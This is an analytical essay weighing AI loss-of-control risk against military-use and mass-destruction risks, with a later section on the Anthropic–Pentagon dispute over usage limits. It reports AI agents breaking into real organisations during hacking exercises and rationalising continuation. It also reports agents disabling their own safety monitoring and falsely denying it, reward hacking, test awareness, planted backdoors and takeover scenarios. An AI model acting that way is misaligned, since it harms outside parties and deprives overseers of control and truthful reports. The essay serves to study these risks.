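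A state that used a foundation model to design a pathogen would also be putting the model to military use, so those who consider military use the gravest risk could reasonably include this case. The two arguments differ most clearly when the attacker is a small group without an army. Laboratory evidence so far suggests that foundation models give such groups modest help.

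## The argument that loss of control deserves priority

In the mass-destruction argument, a person sets out to kill and an AI model helps. The loss-of-control argument needs no such person. Many alignment researchers fear that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and become so capable that people can't stop them. Their case has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming able to do most skilled work, including AI research.
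2. Training can reward a system for gaming the test instead of doing what people want.
3. Tests may fail to reveal this.
4. A takeover by AI systems would be permanent.

Permanence is the easiest of these to accept, since systems that had defeated every attempt to stop them could probably keep doing so. But the list doesn't explain why a system that cheats on tests would seize power. The usual explanation is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody can switch it off. A system that pursued only high scores, for example, would get them most reliably by controlling the people and computers that set them. This argument concerns systems much more capable than today's, and there is far less evidence for it than for cheating.

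### AI systems that do AI research

These researchers worry more about automated AI research than about other automated work because each generation of systems could help build a better one and leave people less time to notice a problem. The evaluator METR (2026) reported in June that agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

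Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is about well-specified tasks, which are the easier part of research, so it is weaker evidence of whether AI systems can decide what is worth studying.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

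### How training can reward the wrong thing

*Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, explains how a system can learn the wrong goal. One way is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In one experiment it describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

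A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right end. Nobody could have told from its behaviour during training whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right.

Reward hacking has become a bigger concern since late 2024, when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. This training method rewards a model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes automatic checks. A model that finds a loophole in the checks gets the same reward as one that writes a good program. CNAS cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat this way also became more likely to sabotage and deceive in other settings.

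This outcome isn't inevitable. In the same line of research, models explicitly permitted to exploit loopholes during training did not develop the broader bad behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released models that were more capable than their predecessors but misbehaved less. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025 that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

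### Why a test may miss it

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10% for the previous Sonnet model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. In March, METR (2026) cited the same problem as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

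Some bad behaviour also appears only under particular conditions. Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of this risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. She works with METR and supports stronger safety standards, so she has no reason to play down the danger. But researchers can't use poor tests to confirm that the danger is large either.

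### How likely researchers think a takeover is

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He did not put a number on "high" in that statement. He argued that this was because training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and they are learning to game the grading.

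In September, Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's figure is more than 1% a year and the experts' figure is under 0.1%. The real gap is probably larger than tenfold, since the experts' figure also includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

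Even the lower estimate could put loss of control first in a ranking by expected deaths. If only a tenth of the experts' 2% referred to human extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be about 0.008%. With 8 billion people alive, that would mean roughly 670,000 expected deaths a year, far more than any published estimate of deaths from mistaken AI-assisted strikes. But the tenth is a guess, and the result also depends on the accuracy of the forecasts.

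In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) doubts that a takeover is close. He argues that agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people for now. A takeover would presumably require a long series of actions. If it required 500, each with a 99% chance of success, and one failure ruined the plan, it would succeed less than 1% of the time.

But agents can notice mistakes and try again, so one failure often doesn't ruin a plan. Skorburg himself expects the gap to close. He worries more about what people will do to close it. He thinks they will rebuild much of their work around AI, and that this could cause harm that is slower but more likely. Franzen worries more that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another, a concern close to the military-use argument.

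### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In 2026, agents did harmful things outside the laboratory that their developers had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much more worrying explanation.

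In all four incidents, the model was doing a hacking exercise. It was instructed to retrieve a secret from a practice machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
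| Internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

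In July Anthropic had called these incidents closer to operational failures. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence changed. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

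Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, then retreated from that claim.

The incidents are strong evidence that safety tests can miss serious problems, since Anthropic says its checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The evidence about the cause is weaker. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning did not become more common during its training runs, which counts against the simplest claim, that rewards had taught it.

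They provide no evidence that Claude wants power. Each model worked alone, kept trying to solve the exercise, and didn't try to hide what it had done. The models also had instructions to hack something and ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the rate is still high for a model that might work unattended.

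### OpenAI's agents

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one case an agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data. A few days later, OpenAI described two more agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

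These cases are closer to the feared scenario than Anthropic's because they involved weaker oversight and a false denial. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, take the wider pattern as a warning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Coordination matters because people can switch off one misbehaving agent more easily than thousands that help one another. But OpenAI's staff eventually stopped these agents, so the cases count as misconduct, not a full loss of control. On 18 August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems,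 according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

### METR's October review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

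The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. METR has since signed an agreement that gives it much wider access for a separate investigation of the four break-ins.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the word "low", because a judgement based on limited capabilities may no longer hold as they grow. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations in the report: its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models get larger. METR's verdict on the July models is therefore compatible with Christiano's warning about the next three years, and contradicts only the claim that those models could already have taken over.

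### Misalignment in a defence system

Armed forces already worry about unreliable software, but misalignment is a different problem. CNAS points out that greater ability usually makes an unreliable system safer, while it can make a misaligned one more dangerous. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a better version will find more of them. Such a system may also pass every test, because its goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour until conditions change.

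Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of a failure that would be easy to miss. An army might reward a system for proposing targets that analysts later confirm, and the system might learn to propose minor targets that are easy to confirm. Its record would look excellent even though it missed the targets that mattered. If the army instead rewarded recommendations that fit existing doctrine, the system might do badly against an enemy who fought in an unfamiliar way. Neither system would be out of control, since officers could still switch it off, but they would first have to notice the problem.

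Misalignment may be more likely in defence than in civilian work. War creates situations that were absent from training, and an enemy will try to create more of them. The usual training also aims to make models honest and harmless, while an armed force may want a model to keep secrets, deceive an opponent and help to kill. CNAS warns that such behaviour might spread from authorised situations to unauthorised ones. It also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them. All of this is plausible, but CNAS notes that little research has examined whether a military setting makes misalignment more likely.

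### How armed deployment could raise the stakes

A misaligned military system could do more harm than a misaligned office assistant that deletes files, because it might influence an attack or even start one. Where a person approves each strike, the system would have to mislead that person. But militaries have reasons to loosen the limits on what these systems can do, since a planning system is more useful when it connects to command systems, and a hacking system when it can reach the open internet. Each extension may make military sense by itself, but together they could give a system the access it would need to do serious damage.

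The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote in an AI strategy memo that its secretary signed on 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define "alignment". According to CNAS, the Pentagon's glossary defines it as how well a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values, so the line may not refer to a takeover.

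The rest of the memo turns the line into policy. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One project is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memo also requires officials to arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

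That schedule is short compared with the time it can take to discover a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find out until August, about six months after it released the finished model. Soldiers could have been using the model for five months by then under the 30-day schedule. The Pentagon's argument for speed still deserves weight, because an army that waits for perfect alignment might never adopt the technology and could lose a war to one that didn't wait. CNAS warns about the risks but still calls the urgency of US policy appropriate.

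Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it could search its own records, and it later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer usually can't search records on a classified network, so the military would have to do it. But a properly isolated network also makes it much harder for a model to escape. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if its tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

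Armed forces also want models that rarely refuse, and the Pentagon's strategy requires models without usage limits on lawful military work. Fewer refusals would not necessarily make loss of control more likely, since a model that refuses a lawful order is in one sense less under its operator's control. The risk depends on how developers reduce refusals. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised its attack, it became much less likely to continue. Training that eliminated this sensitivity along with unwanted refusals would remove a useful check on unauthorised attacks.

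### Whether a takeover would need military access

Someone who puts loss of control first could object that it does not depend on military use. The 2026 incidents happened in AI companies' tests and internal systems, and the agents needed no weapons. CNAS considers misalignment hardest to reverse in two areas, hacking and AI research, and neither requires a military customer. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to computers outside its operator's control, leaving the operator few ways to change it or shut it down. A model that does AI research might introduce its own faults into later models.

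Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen. He was not describing a military system, but a system with that much reach might also get into military networks without authorization, or pay and persuade people to do what it could not do itself.

The objection is right that a takeover would not need military deployment, so keeping foundation models out of armies would leave much of the danger in place. But military deployment could still add to the danger. People can cut off a data centre's electricity, and governments can send soldiers to do it. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have to prevent this, which would be easier if it already helped to run an army. With military access, a less capable system could succeed, or one that failed could kill many people first.

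How much military use adds to the risk of losing control depends on how capable the system is. A military contract would make little difference if the system could defeat every government from a commercial data centre, but it could make a great deal of difference, particularly in hacking, if the system were only slightly more capable than the agents of 2026. CNAS expects national security agencies to be among the first to face models that copy themselves, because they are the most likely to use models with the strongest offensive cyber skills.

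Military demand could also affect models that no military uses. The Pentagon's strategy makes delivery within 30 days of release a main criterion for buying future models. A developer can still test a model for as long as it likes before release, but longer testing gives competitors time to offer a newer one. CNAS already considers developers likely to underinvest in alignment because they compete so hard for customers, and the US military is a very large customer.

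## Whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another

Some people who consider military use the gravest AI risk also believe that talk of engineered pandemics and AI takeovers makes the present danger worse. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a strong version of this complaint, arguing that automated weapons already target neighbourhoods while attention, money and even regulation increasingly go to a still-theoretical superintelligence.

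The complaint about talk of future catastrophe combines three claims that need different evidence. Such talk might take public attention from present harm, take money and researchers from work on it, or help companies and governments justify military AI. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters could go on worrying about air strikes while donors stopped paying anyone to investigate them.

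### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

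The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms were small and inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
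| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it is evidence against distraction. The fall of 0.42, which would be the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points with 95% confidence.

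This result doesn't prove that the distraction claim is untrue, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof. The participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the complaint is about years of news coverage. They could also give every harm a high rating, while a newspaper has to choose which stories to put on its front page. And the immediate harms that worried them most included bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments don't show what happens to concern about air strikes.

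Existential risk may compete poorly for public attention in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Governments differ from individuals because a minister or a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulation. The state laws that omit targeting are consistent with the complaint, but they are weak evidence of displacement because the legislatures had little power over the armed forces.

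In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and openly narrowed its remit. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it limited its work to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The Center, a US group that campaigned for AI safety laws, objected that this neglected systems that simply malfunction, including on the battlefield. The Center compared the new approach to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. The focus on deliberate misuse threatened to displace concern about both loss of control and unreliable military software.

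### Money and researchers

Research on AI safety has grown fast. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Papers on safety, defined to include misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4%). They overtook papers on ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

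One subject can gain share without another shrinking if the total grows, and the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Papers focused on race, the present harm that most concerns Silva, rose from 17 to 69 over the same period, and their share of the total rose slightly, from 0.24% to 0.34%. Silva's stronger finding is that the two kinds of research barely overlap. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. Part of that gap results from the method, which put each paper in exactly one class and defined ethics by harm to people and groups.

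Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a different balance of safety and ethics papers at a similar set of conferences. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. About 83% of collaborations were within one field. Individual researchers are less divided than this suggests, since about half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Co-authorship is also a poor test of displacement, because two fields can both grow even if their researchers never work together.

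Neither pair of categories matches the dispute over military AI. A paper on errors in targeting software could count as ethics, safety, or ordinary reliability research.

The funding data are worse. Donors who care about catastrophic risk publish some totals:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.
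- Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.
- The largest funder's AI programme listed 184 grants in 2025, according to the same bulletin, which relies on estimates for several other donors.

There seems to be no comparable total for research on civilian harm from military AI, so nobody can say whether one has grown at the expense of the other. Even with both totals, we would need to know what the donors would have funded otherwise. A fund set up to prevent global catastrophes would probably not have funded investigations of air strikes, but it might well have given more to biosecurity, which received less than a tenth as much as AI. If concern about AI does divert money, other work on catastrophic risk is more likely to lose funding than work on military harm, though some AI grants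 may also pay for work on AI and biology.

The clearest loss of staff occurred when the Pentagon cut its own civilian-harm teams by about 90%. No public evidence links that decision to worry about superintelligence.

### What a risk threshold is

The most serious charge is that talk of catastrophe helps put unsafe AI into armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base this charge on how engineers decide whether a dangerous technology is safe enough.

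A society decides how much risk it will tolerate in return for a technology's benefits. That decision sets a risk threshold, above which someone has to reduce the risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. He chose that figure because people already accept risks of about that size in daily life.

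Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular piece of equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor overheats once every five years and that a neighbour will die if the emergency shutdown fails. If *p* is the chance that the shutdown fails when needed, Starr's limit requires

0.2 × *p* = 0.0001, so *p* = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The shutdown may fail no more than once in 2,000 uses, a rate of 0.05%. Industry grades protective systems by "safety integrity levels" from 1 to 4, and this rate falls in level 3, which covers failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Level 1, the least demanding, allows up to 10%.

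The requirement always applies to a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific aircraft design against rules for that kind of aircraft, and have no general test for whether "vehicles" are safe.

### The argument of *Safety Co-Option*

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set thresholds of this kind for AI, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards. These groups justify moving quickly by citing a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks. They also use safety engineering terms more loosely than safety engineers do, so a system can appear to meet a standard that nobody has applied to it.

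One example is "safety case", which to an engineer means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument has to show that the system meets a limit set beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set the limits. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which may have little to do with how an army would use the model.

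This part of the argument is persuasive. An army can learn little from a model's score on general reasoning problems about how often the model will mistake a school for a barracks, and it cannot test a model against "the model should not cause a catastrophe" because that requirement sets no measurable threshold. The US military could build on MIL-STD-882, its existing standard for defining acceptable risk in its systems.

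Applying a nuclear-style threshold to targeting is harder than the paper suggests. To show that a targeting system fails less than 0.05% of the time, testers would need it to get about 6,000 realistic cases right in a row, and they would need to know the correct answer to each. This estimate uses the same rule of thumb that limits what 81 years without a huge war can prove. Maven's published accuracy of about 60% at identifying objects is far below even level 1, but the comparison is unfair if people check its output, because the threshold applies to the whole process, including human checks, and not just the software.

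It is also unclear whose tolerance of risk should count. People who live near a reactor get electricity from it and can vote for the government that regulates it, but the families of Minab had no such benefit and no vote in the United States. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise that setting a threshold means deciding whom it protects, and they want international humanitarian law to guide that decision. But public deliberation in the attacking country could easily produce a threshold that favours its own soldiers over foreign civilians.

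They also refuse to judge AI against human performance, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test AI separately, but what analysts would have done without it still matters, because an army that rejects a faulty program may go back to a worse method.

### Whether existential-risk talk promotes military AI

Some well-known writers link catastrophic AI risk to national competition. In *The free world must prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage within years. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could help rogue actors make viruses and raise the odds of a war between great powers. They also call AI weapons and AI in command and control increasingly essential, though they want people to approve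 attacks that could escalate a conflict. Alexandr Wang ran the military contractor Scale AI at the time, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion that military AI is increasingly essential.

Others start from the same fears and reach the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks himself was lead author of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treated the military AI arms race as a source of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would be decisive, but then a rival has reason to attack before the leader gets there, unless the rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or expects to win. A rival is unlikely to misunderstand the stakes, since the leader races because it expects its rivals to understand them. The project would be too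 large to hide. If the rival expects to win, the race is close and the leader may lose it. Racing also leaves less time to work out how to control superintelligence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to put safety and cooperation first.

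Fear of catastrophe doesn't reliably lead to support for military AI. People who want to race to build advanced AI and people who oppose the race both believe it will soon be enormously powerful. That belief may alarm a general even if he ignores all the warnings that come with it. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The recommendation depends on the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful, but not on fear of extinction.

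The Pentagon's own reasons are mostly about rivalry. In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Department of War describes military AI as a race and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The memo never mentions extinction or superintelligence, and one heading dismisses "Utopian Idealism". Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a speech that month, listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department was "blowing up these barriers". He might have meant making tests faster rather than skipping them, but either way he justified it by speed.

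The memo does lend some support to the complaint about vocabulary. It weighs the danger of moving slowly against "imperfect alignment" rather than a failure rate or a number of wrongly chosen targets. Khlaaf and Myers West had warned that once "safety" came to mean speculation about a model's intentions, politicians could easily dismiss it. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that countries would win the AI future by building things such as power plants. It is unclear whether Vance would have been more receptive to safety engineering under its old name.

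The order of events also counts against a large role for existential-risk talk. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, years before ChatGPT led governments to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. Companies that worry about catastrophe have since helped supply military AI, and their reputation for caution may have made it easier to buy. But Anthropic, one of these companies, also refused two military uses. There is fairly good evidence that arms-race talk weakens standards, but only thin evidence that existential-risk talk adds much to that effect.

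### The reverse charge

Concern about present harm could also displace concern about larger dangers, and some critics have openly asked for that. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* answers, as its title suggests, that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. For example, a government that acted only on harms it could already count would not prepare for a pandemic until people were sick.

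Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own field. They write that international relations scholars have focused overwhelmingly on AI built for specific tasks and its effect on war, and have mostly missed the possibility that people could lose control of much more capable AI. Someone who studies only targeting errors could make the same mistake, because studying a program that picks the wrong building reveals little about one that hides what it is doing.

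There is no good measurement of this effect either. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so the data could show whether such stories reduce fear of catastrophe, but the article focuses mainly on whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about immediate harms. Growing donations and research output suggest that work on catastrophic AI risk has not suffered so far.

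The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to politics and society can make other existential risks worse. An army that tested its targeting software properly and kept full records would kill fewer civilians by mistake and have a better chance of noticing a system that pursued the wrong goal. The two concerns are more likely to compete for people than to conflict as ideas. Few engineers can examine a frontier model for hidden goals, and many of them could also examine one for targeting errors, but they can't spend the same hours on both.

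## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a risk to national security. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, though neither claimed that military AI should have no limits.

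### The contracts of July 2025

The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, but said little about their contents. Sam Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and described it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and join its tabletop exercises. The Pentagon could also brief them on military operations and threats.

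The contracts had the companies forecast the risks of their own future models, which Khlaaf told Biddle was a conflict of interest. The companies know the most about models they haven't released, so their forecasts are useful, but the Pentagon would need someone independent to check them.

A second report by Biddle in The Intercept, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), concerns a contract document that describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted that within hours, and days later said it was not final. The records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. They also don't show which refusals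 the Pentagon wanted to reduce, and some refusals, such as declining to read classified reports, protect nobody.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions if it wanted Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

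Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare because it considered the model too unreliable for a task where a mistake could kill people. It also refused to allow its use for mass surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators had not anticipated.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and threatened Anthropic with two nearly opposite measures. He could exclude the company as a danger to national security, or he could declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He chose exclusion. The court's order, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give most of the dates:

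| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
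| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California strikes down one of two designations |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upholds the other by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November, with no settlement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

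### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It stated three red lines, which look slightly stricter than Anthropic's two: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But The Intercept reports that the agreement's wording allows any use the government considers legal. If so, OpenAI's terms mostly restate existing law, which would explain why the Pentagon accepted them after rejecting Anthropic's. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI has published only extracts of the agreement.

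The amended contract lets OpenAI place engineers with military staff, including at combatant commands. These engineers might see more of how the military uses the model than Anthropic could, although their job is to help the military use it. The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely before releasing the contract.

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use" in classified settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The released Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence because the Pentagon had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks. By early May, the Pentagon had deals for classified and other special military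 networks with seven companies (Hashim, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*, 2026), but not with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but its refusal did not deny the Pentagon much, because a customer can avoid a limit that only one supplier insists on by switching to another supplier.

### Why two courts disagreed

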